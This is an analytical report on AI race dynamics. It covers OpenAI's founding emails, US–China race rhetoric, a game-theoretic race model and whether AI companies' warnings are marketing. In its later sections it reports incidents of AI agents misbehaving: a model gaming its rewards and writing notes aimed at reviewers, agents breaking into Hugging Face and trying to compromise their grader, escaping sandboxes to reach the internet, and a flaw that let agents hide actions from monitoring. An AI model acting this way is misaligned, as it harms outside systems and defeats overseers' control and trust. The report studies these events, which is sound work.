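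Musk testified in April 2026 that his alarm about AI crystallised in 2015, when Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, predicted that AI would bring utopia and criticised him for favouring humans over digital life. Fortune (2026) quotes Musk as saying, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a ‘specieist’". Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission, so he had a reason to present its founding as an attempt to protect humanity.

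Emails from 2015 support his main point that the founders wanted to get ahead of Google. On 25 May Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from the court file. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world.

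A fuller collection, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, contains the plan Altman sent a month later. The laboratory would create "the first general AI" and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology when the right use was not obvious. Altman was also preparing a public letter on regulation, and he suggested waiting to release it until the laboratory was under way. Musk agreed to all of these proposals.

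Warnings about superintelligence contributed to this plan by making the stakes seem high, but fear of AI alone would not have produced it, since someone who thinks a technology could end humanity might campaign to ban it. Altman decided to build AI because he also believed that nobody could stop it and that it mattered who came first, and he did not trust Google to be the one.

Competition affected the laboratory's plans even before it opened. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. On the day of the announcement in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his recruits. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000. By February 2016, Musk was telling colleagues that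 they had to hire the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind".

Later warnings changed how OpenAI planned to share its work but did not stop the work. In January 2016 an unnamed correspondent told Musk that giving away AI research might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, answered that the laboratory should become less open as it got closer to AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped recruitment.

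In July 2017 Sutskever advised the founders to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage" as part of building safe AGI. Within a week Musk told American governors that AI was "far more dangerous than nukes" and asked them to regulate it. In *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence*, a post introducing a podcast on this history, Gregory uses the episode to argue that the people most worried about AI became the ones accelerating it. He also blames everyone else's "boundless capacity to ignore" such warnings. Musk might have felt less need to compete if he had expected governments to write the rules he asked for.

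The founders soon feared one another as well. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that Hassabis might create one, so they objected to a structure that would let Musk do the same. OpenAI (2024), which is Musk's opponent in court, says he had demanded majority ownership and absolute control. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk wanted to put OpenAI inside his car company, Tesla, which he called the only path that could "hope to hold a candle to Google". He resigned as co-chair in February 2018 and started a rival, xAI, in 2023. By then, worry about one company controlling AGI had helped to produce a second company, OpenAI, and one of its founders had started a third.

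### What would have happened anyway

Warnings sped up AI only if it would have come more slowly without them. Some of the best evidence against a large effect comes from the email in which Sutskever asked for more hardware. He wrote that the previous five years had shown that neural networks, an old and simple idea, were right all along but needed modern computers to work. He estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's laboratories, had about 100,000 graphics processors and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000, while OpenAI had 600. His forecasts in the same email were less reliable, since he expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, but the processor counts concerned what his rivals already owned. The counts suggest that two very large companies were investing heavily for reasons of their own.

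Researchers' pay is similar evidence. In February 2016 Brockman listed competitors' pay and offers. Facebook was paying one researcher $800,000 a year, mostly in shares, and Google was paying another $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares. Apple was offering people $550,000. Google and Facebook were paying these two researchers before OpenAI had hired either of them, though OpenAI's arrival may have pushed some offers up.

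OpenAI did make a difference, though. According to the *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, DeepMind underestimated how much AI would improve with larger models and more computing power, and it fell behind for a while around 2019. OpenAI pursued that approach and launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, recalls a Forbes report that OpenAI nearly didn't release it. Without OpenAI, the companies with the most hardware might have taken longer to build large language models or to let the public use them. A very long delay seems unlikely, because Google's researchers had published the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017. A few years is a reasonable guess, but the documents don't contain enough evidence for a much firmer estimate.

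If Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both stayed silent, the race might have begun a little later, but with fewer people trying to make it safe. They helped create the community of researchers who now work on AI safety. Musk reportedly put AI on a list of the five things that would most affect humanity's future when he was a student, about twenty years before Bostrom's book appeared. He might have funded a laboratory without reading about the dangers, and its founders might then have had no reason to discuss safety.

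The founders' motives are also difficult to separate. In the September 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their own decisions. In an October 2022 email that Willison quotes, Altman told OpenAI's board that one proposed step would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Either fear of a dangerous race or a wish for fewer competitors could explain this argument.

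No court has ruled on why the founders created OpenAI or whether it made the world safer. The jury in Musk's lawsuit found unanimously on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). She had made it clear early on that she did not want a debate over AI's dangers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The parties also chose which emails to publish, and each had an interest in making the other look greedy.

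### Race talk between countries

Talk of a race with China was influencing OpenAI's founders by 2017. On 21 July Musk forwarded them an article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He warned that China would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and suggested this might be another reason to change course. Brockman answered with a three-stage path for OpenAI, from nonprofit to company to "Government project (when: ??)". The Chinese plan concerned farming, manufacturing, domestic security and surveillance, all of which a government could want without having heard of superintelligence.

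Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* was an early academic warning about race rhetoric, which presents AI development as a contest that one company or country must win. They argued that such rhetoric could do harm even if nobody was racing yet, because it makes careful discussion and cooperation harder. It could also start a real race, in which developers would neglect safety and countries would be more likely to come into conflict.

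In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that combined warning with race rhetoric. He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible and superintelligence would follow soon after, giving whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He wanted the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China, and expected Washington to set up a national AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In November 2024 the US commission on relations with China issued its call for a Manhattan Project-style effort. The 2025 scenario "AI 2027" told a similar story to Aschenbrenner's, of rival American and Chinese projects.

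The commissioners may have taken the idea from Aschenbrenner, but the five-month gap and the shared comparison aren't enough to prove it. The Manhattan Project is the best-known American crash programme, and Altman had used the same comparison in his private email nine years earlier. The commission exists to study the risks of America's relationship with China, so its members were likely to see a new technology as a contest anyway. To show influence, a historian would need drafts, testimony or a commissioner's own account. Such evidence exists for OpenAI, because its founders wrote down their reasons while they were deciding.

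Other events also encouraged governments to think of AI as a race. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek built models that competed with Western ones despite American export controls. When the White House called its July 2025 action plan *Winning the Race*, officials could cite China as a real competitor.

People who use race rhetoric do not always oppose restraint. Less than two months after his newspaper advertisement about the "AI War", Alexandr Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller cites that paper for the unusual proposal that the United States might deliberately leave its AI infrastructure open to attack to reassure its rivals.

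Mueller advises the country that leads in AI not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival, because a frightened government may attack before the technology exists. He doubts that the US government could do much to calm expectations, because companies seeking investment have more influence over them.

Mueller also recommended that the two countries hold talks on reducing risk. A year later, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called it simply an AI dialogue. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee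 at each company. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

Years of race rhetoric had not made such talks impossible, which counts against the most pessimistic version of Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's concern. The agreements are too recent to have changed how anyone builds AI. They also don't show that forecasts of superintelligence persuaded the two leaders to talk, even though the American name for the dialogue includes the word "superintelligence". AI companies had already paused some of their own work after security incidents that summer, so officials had a more immediate reason to talk.

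### How a race can make everyone less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show why competing teams might neglect safety. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The outcome depends only on the winner's s, which is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster.

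Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. When e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is roughly how Musk wrote about DeepMind.

Suppose that two teams competing with each other are bitter enemies, so e = 1, and that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, where μ = 1. Team A has a capability of 0.8 and Team B has 0.5. The result depends on what the teams know.

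If neither team knows any capabilities, not even its own, both face the same choice. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of its rival is worth s × e to the team. But the team had a one-in-two chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

s × e / μ = 1/2, so s = μ / 2e = 1/2.

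Both choose 0.5. Team A wins by 0.3 to 0, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If each team knows only its own capability, the solution for two teams is s = c / (1 + e). Team A chooses a safety level of 0.4 and Team B chooses 0.25. A wins again, by 0.4 to 0.25, but the chance of disaster is now 60%. A weaker team takes more risk because it has little chance of winning safely.

If both capabilities are public, A only has to make sure that B gives up. A leads by 0.3, so B can overtake it only by setting its own safety more than 0.3 below A's. If A chooses a safety level of 0.3, B could only draw level, even by abandoning every precaution, and its AI would then certainly cause a disaster. B has nothing to gain, so A wins with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

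These figures apply to one pair of teams. Averaging over all possible pairs with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives the following chances of disaster:

| Two-team race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the second row, capability varies more, so cutting precautions gives a smaller advantage. Two teams that don't know either team's capability then choose complete safety. If they learn that their capabilities are close, the leader cuts its precautions to stay ahead, which raises the risk. Learning that their capabilities are far apart can't offset this increase, because the leader was already completely safe.

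The last row shows that more information can reduce the danger. When enmity is lower and each team already knows its own capability, making both teams' capabilities public lowers the danger from 56% to 42%. The model's safest case is still the one in which neither team knows any capability, including its own, but companies that test their systems every day can hardly return to that.

### Which assumptions matter

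The result depends on a winner-take-all race in which safety only slows a team down. If customers refused to buy unreliable AI, precautions would bring in money and teams would have less reason to drop them. In this race, the teams also can't negotiate, and no government punishes a reckless team. Each team decides how safe to be based only on what the others are likely to choose.

The model also assumes that every team already knows exactly how likely its AI is to cause a disaster. The information that raises the danger is about capabilities, so the result does not imply that people should keep quiet about risks. If real developers underestimate the chance of disaster, an accurate warning could persuade them to choose a higher safety level. The same warning could lead them to choose a lower one if it raises e by convincing them that a rival's victory would be intolerable. In the same months,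 OpenAI's founders wrote about both safety and the horror of DeepMind winning, so both effects may have influenced them.

The model also applies to OpenAI's decision to enter the race. If a third team joins the race in the table's first row, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when nobody knows any capability, and from 67% to 75% when everything is public. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging groups to merge. But when teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger if capability matters enough, because a weak team is then less likely to win. Altman and Musk would have objected that the model omits their main purpose. They wanted several groups to have AI so that no single person could rule with it, and the model has no separate penalty for such a dictatorship.

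Hassabis, who is on the other side of the contest, now describes a similar danger. In June 2026 he spoke of "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). He asked for "smart regulation" quick enough to keep up.

### Can competition also produce rules?

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that rivals may want to regulate parts of the race because they are competing. They accept that ordinary arms control won't work for AI. Inspectors can visit a nuclear plant without learning much about a country's other weapons, but to check what an AI model is for, inspectors would probably need its algorithms and training data, which would reveal military and commercial secrets. The same model might also plan deliveries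 for both a supermarket and an army.

Vaynman and Volpe therefore want the leading countries and companies to form an "AI cartel" that makes military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI. For example, members could put verifiable digital marks in military systems, run them on special hardware or keep them on separate networks. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to buy advanced military AI from its members. Each leading power would benefit because it could see what its rivals were building and would have less reason to prepare for the worst.

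Policy can create such differences, as it did with rockets. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. Military planners then moved missiles into hardened underground silos so they would survive an attack, while civilian agencies kept launchers above ground to carry heavier loads. By the 1970s the two were easy to tell apart, although nobody had made these choices for arms control.

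Companies might join the cartel for commercial reasons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, began partly to keep competition among exporters fair and only later took on preventing nuclear proliferation. AI companies could likewise accept rules in return for government contracts and access to markets. The White House accord shows that large AI companies are willing to sign an agreement, but this one is voluntary, covers only American firms and does not separate military from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe leave the cartel's detailed rules to future work, and they note that some forms of governance could protect the leading companies by keeping new competitors out.

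The cartel would mark AI that armies use, but it would do little about the danger that Armstrong and colleagues describe, because a company could still cut precautions to train a more powerful model first. Two other contributors disagree about whether speed itself is the problem. Miles Brundage thinks rivalry already makes companies careless and that the consequences will grow with AI's capabilities. Sarah Kreps is more worried about a long period in which countries misjudge one another's progress, and she thinks a faster and more transparent race might shorten it. Public information about capabilities could therefore reduce the risk of a war through miscalculation while making an accident more likely.

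The incentive to race depends largely on how big an advantage the first developer would gain. Armstrong and colleagues assume that coming first decides everything, so the temptation to cut safety is very strong. Vaynman and Volpe expect the leading powers to reach major advances at nearly the same time. They concede that cooperation would fail if a country could keep a secret lead for long or use AGI to eliminate its adversaries. A government that believes Aschenbrenner's forecast of a decisive lead would have good reason to cheat on a cartel, while one that expects its rivals to catch up within months could keep the rules with little risk.

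## Are the AI companies' own warnings a form of marketing?

Some of the people who warn most about powerful AI are also racing to build it. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay asking his industry to slow down. About ten weeks later his company, Anthropic, went public on the Nasdaq. The share sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). By then some readers had called the essay a marketing ploy for the sale. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, counts this view among the more cynical reactions.

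### What critics accuse the companies of

A company that calls its product dangerous also tells customers that the product is powerful. Investors hear the same message and may pay more for a share in something that could change the world. In 2023 the journalist Brian Merchant wrote that OpenAI need not worry about scaring people off when it was selling "the fearsome power that your service promises". Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quoted him alongside many of Sam Altman's frightening remarks.

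Governments may respond to these warnings with rules, which a rich company can follow more easily than a small rival. Trump asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In reply, *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express cited the economist George Stigler, who held that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that Anthropic already has a marketing department, called "existential risk". Unlike criti-hype, these warnings come from the company itself.

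The computer scientist Cal Newport calls AI companies' warnings about their own products "doom trolling". He was reacting to a June 2026 Anthropic report on AI that improves itself. In *Dear AI Companies*, a post about his New York Times article, he imagines Ford announcing that its F-150 trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport argues that if the companies believe their products might cause widespread harm, they must stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

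The truck comparison leaves out one reason to carry on. If Ford stops making a dangerous truck, the danger from that truck ends. If Anthropic stopped, people would still be exposed to whatever its rivals built, and Anthropic would have less influence over how they built it. Amodei (2026) makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he writes that holding back may simply place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". So he can believe the warning and keep building without contradicting himself. But the argument is very convenient, since it justifies the company in doing what will make it rich, and Altman used much the same argument in 2015 to justify starting OpenAI.

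Newport also says that companies can build useful products without any fear of catastrophe. A month after he wrote this, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt, so the incident doesn't refute him, but the companies can now cite a real event in their warnings as well as forecasts.

### How to judge without knowing the motive

Nobody can observe a company's motives, and even *AGI Hype*, a forum post on how the industry profits from talk about advanced AI, concedes that evidence of intentions is impossible to present. Outsiders can still check whether a company gives something up to act on its warnings, whether independent people confirm its claims, and whether it supports rules that would bind it.

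A cost is informative only if it exceeds what the company gains by paying it. Suppose that delaying a model loses a company $1 billion in sales and improves its reputation by an amount worth $2 billion. A company that cares only about profit would delay, and so would one that fears the model. If the better reputation were worth only $0.5 billion, the first company would release the model immediately, and one that still delayed would probably be sincere. Let c be the cost, b the benefit to the company and h the value it places on sparing other people harm:

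- a company that cares only about profit acts when b > c
- a company that also cares about the harm acts when b + h > c.

The two behave differently only when c is between b and b + h. In practice b is hard to estimate, because it includes the lawsuits and security breaches the company avoids as well as the good publicity.

### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic first had what it calls Mythos-class models in February 2026. In April, according to Gizmodo, it said it would not release Mythos to the public because of cybersecurity concerns. It let a limited set of partners use the model for defence, and made Mythos-class models generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards. In a reply to a critic, reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that by waiting, Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months.

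The limited release is also consistent with the claim that the warnings are marketing. Describing a model as too dangerous to sell is memorable advertising, and partners who use it early are likely to become its first large customers. Anthropic's sales grew while it waited. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives $16.29 billion for the first half of the year. The first two rows of the table follow from these figures.

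| Months of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | What it held back or paused |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | about $4.8 billion | Mythos-class models, from February; three days of training that it discarded |
| April to June | about $11.5 billion | Mythos-class models, until June; changes to its training environments; most new product features |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | outside security tests of unreleased models; its riskier training environments |

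Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, although the company kept its strongest models from the general public for much of that time. Revenue might have grown even faster with an earlier release, so the delay could have cost the company a lot, but these figures don't show how much. The blogger thezvi accepts that Anthropic's safety measures were expensive and sees no "nefarious schemes" behind them. He also thinks that other legitimate considerations left the company no choice in several cases.

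Some lesser-known measures are better evidence that the companies are sincere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview in February. The model had begun to game its rewards and was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer. In April the company froze all changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks models practise on, for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

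Anthropic did all this before the summer's incidents, and customers would have noticed little except the missing features, so it had little publicity value at the time. But it had commercial value, because broken training tasks produce worse models, and any owner would worry about a model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, as Anthropic says Mythos was.

### The summer pauses

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

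In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended on 1 October. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software it used, escaped their enclosures and reached the live internet. The pause was more than a gesture, because OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses.

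Anthropic responded similarly in July and August. It stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed human review.

OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and OpenAI acknowledges that the first did not halt all research. Amodei hopes that slowing down could buy "an extra year or two". Both companies also had ordinary reasons to stop. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and even a company unconcerned about human extinction would want to avoid lawsuits from them. In the inequality, b was probably large that summer. The pauses are good evidence that the companies took the security problem seriously, but much weaker evidence of whether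 their leaders believe the gravest warnings.

### What outsiders have confirmed

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, supplied some of the clearest confirmation. On 4 August it reported that Claude Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and ran it without its usual cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have used this version. But the institute does not sell Claude, and the actions it reported resembled three incidents that Anthropic had disclosed five days earlier.

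METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in and found that the agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new weaknesses. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs when The Straits Times published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) in October.

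These checks concern what AI agents have already done, so they can't confirm Amodei's forecast. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a more capable swarm "could be capable" of taking over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That wording means he would not be proved wrong if no such attack happened. Outside review can also be reassuring. According to thezvi, METR questioned the methodology of a risk report but affirmed that the risk was low.

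A company might promote a model by warning that it is too powerful, but it would have little marketing reason to admit that its own tests had failed. Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has also said that it sometimes accidentally trained models on their written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because such training might teach them to hide what they are really doing.

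On another occasion Anthropic played the danger down. It wrote to Congress that the incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from the letter. If its managers had thought that fear of Claude was good for business, they would have had a reason to emphasize the danger instead. A wish to protect the company's reputation explains the letter better.

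### Rules that would bind the companies

Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", which called for more coordination on the speed of AI development. Amodei's September essay turned the idea into three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
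3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) calls this a serious measure that no other laboratory had, but points out that letting others watch is different from slowing down. Altman promised the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk's post, "Dario is right", does not commit him to anything.

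The second step needs an exemption from American competition law, which normally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. The third includes a "speed limit" on AI that builds its own successors, which Amodei compares to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles but can't tell whether a data centre is training an AI's successor or answering users' questions. Within three days of the essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". Amodei therefore risked little by supporting limits that governments were likely to refuse.

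Limits on the pace of AI development might even suit Anthropic's chief executive, because the leading company stays ahead if every company has to move at the same pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was in the lead when he asked everyone to slow down.

Support for legislation is harder to dismiss as marketing. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He also says that in a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for the government to have the power to block model releases. Officials could use that power against any company, including Anthropic, which would have more to lose than most because it has some of the strongest models.

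Anthropic also shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, the AI safety advocate Amodei was replying to, argues that the bill would have made it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a company's systems. thezvi found the bill stronger than an earlier proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Calvin also criticizes Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause even if others did not, and for having a compliance framework with no binding provisions on how it uses its models internally.

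Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility, and accepts that he could have handled some other matters on Calvin's list better. Anthropic's record suggests that it welcomes being watched and would accept some government power to stop it, but wants to set its own pace until that power exists. Either a sincere company or one concerned mainly with sales might want this.

### What the money shows

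*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 13 times the $2.5 billion of a year earlier. Frightening talk is a poor explanation for most of this growth, because customers generally pay according to how much they use the models. A firm might try a coding tool after reading that it is dangerous, but it won't keep paying large bills unless the tool is useful. In the year to the end of September, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000.

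The growth was also steep before 2026. Financial Express reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Amodei was already asking the US Senate for AI regulation in 2023, when there was no share sale to promote, which counts against the idea that he invented his concern to help the listing. Because he was already giving warnings then, nobody can compare the company's growth with and without them.

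Investors are different because they pay for what they expect a company to earn in the future. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and similar rights. That was roughly 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion. Buyers needed to believe that AI would become far more useful, and Amodei's claim that progress had become drastically faster gave them a reason. The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). No one has separated the effect of his warnings on that price from that of the sales figures.

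In its prospectus, the document describing the company to potential shareholders, Anthropic acknowledged that AI could evolve beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control". It also valued the world's knowledge work at $40 trillion and presented that as its opportunity, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, notes that the company also acknowledged that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with AI agents.

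Warnings in a prospectus have a legal purpose, since shareholders can sue a company that hides serious risks from them. But warnings can also expose a company to lawsuits. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. The plaintiffs could use years of public warnings to argue that the companies knew of the danger.

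Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary", and not to bend to business or political pressure. New shareholders can't easily force him to break this promise, and they can't force him to keep it, because the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors.

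Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the sale, so it could afford to delay a model for a while, but a slowdown of a year or two would be very expensive.

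### Why a sincere warning can still sell

Many people at Anthropic seem to mean what they say. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned in September 2026 and warned that his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment at the company, agreed with him and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Coxon's decision to give up his job suggests that he wasn't trying to promote the company. But his resignation helped bring safety concerns into the mainstream just before Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his essay, and it probably made readers more receptive to it.

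A warning's effect depends on what listeners do with it, and they can't see the speaker's motive. A bank's head of security who hears that a new model is alarmingly good at breaking into computers may sign a contract for it that week, so that the bank has it before criminals do. She would do the same whether the speaker was terrified or just selling software.

New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* argued in 2023 that Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, stayed in the news and looked like experts on the future because of their alarm about AI. Their alarm may also have been sincere.

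Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to the conclusion that companies should set the pace. He wants readers to take Amodei just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. This is a better use of the warnings than trying to guess how frightened Amodei is. If commercial pressure drives companies towards recklessness, as Amodei writes, it also acts on Anthropic, and sincere executives need outside control almost as much as cynical ones.

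## Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out present concerns, or move people to act?

Even sincere warnings about powerful AI take up newspaper space and parliamentary time. Many researchers who study existing AI object that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination, surveillance, working conditions and accountability for machines' mistakes. Software already makes decisions about people in these areas, so if these researchers are right, people trying to protect human control in the future may be weakening it today. Those who give the warnings hope that frightened voters will demand safeguards.

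The complaint that warnings of catastrophe crowd out present concerns became common in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems. In May leading scientists and company heads signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The journal *Nature* responded in June with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

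### Why attention to one danger might cost another

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) give a careful version of the complaint that warnings of catastrophe crowd out present concerns. They wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions. They agree that long-term risks deserve attention, but they object to how longtermists set priorities. Longtermists believe that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions.

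If a trillion people will live in the future unless humanity goes extinct, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point has an expected value of 0.01 × 1 trillion = 10 billion lives. A project that spares a million people from unfair decisions by a benefits agency's software ranks far lower by this measure, however good the evidence for it. Loi and colleagues add that the one percent is a matter of judgment, because there are no past cases to count, and that this kind of calculation can't properly weigh a person's rights. They conclude that work on extinction and work on present harms stay at odds "because one framework is designed to override the other".

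This objection applies only to people who make that calculation. Someone can also fear extinction for the sake of the eight billion people alive now, and the same project is then worth 80 million lives even if future generations aren't counted. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, adds that "long-term" has become a misleading label, since many experts had come to expect the decisive breakthrough within ten years. Häggström, a mathematician, says he sympathizes mostly with AI safety, the field that studies these extreme risks.

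Loi and colleagues also look at funding. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship programme placed an adviser in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. So people worried about extinction gained influence, but it doesn't follow that Heinrich neglected discrimination, or that the money would otherwise have gone to fighting it.

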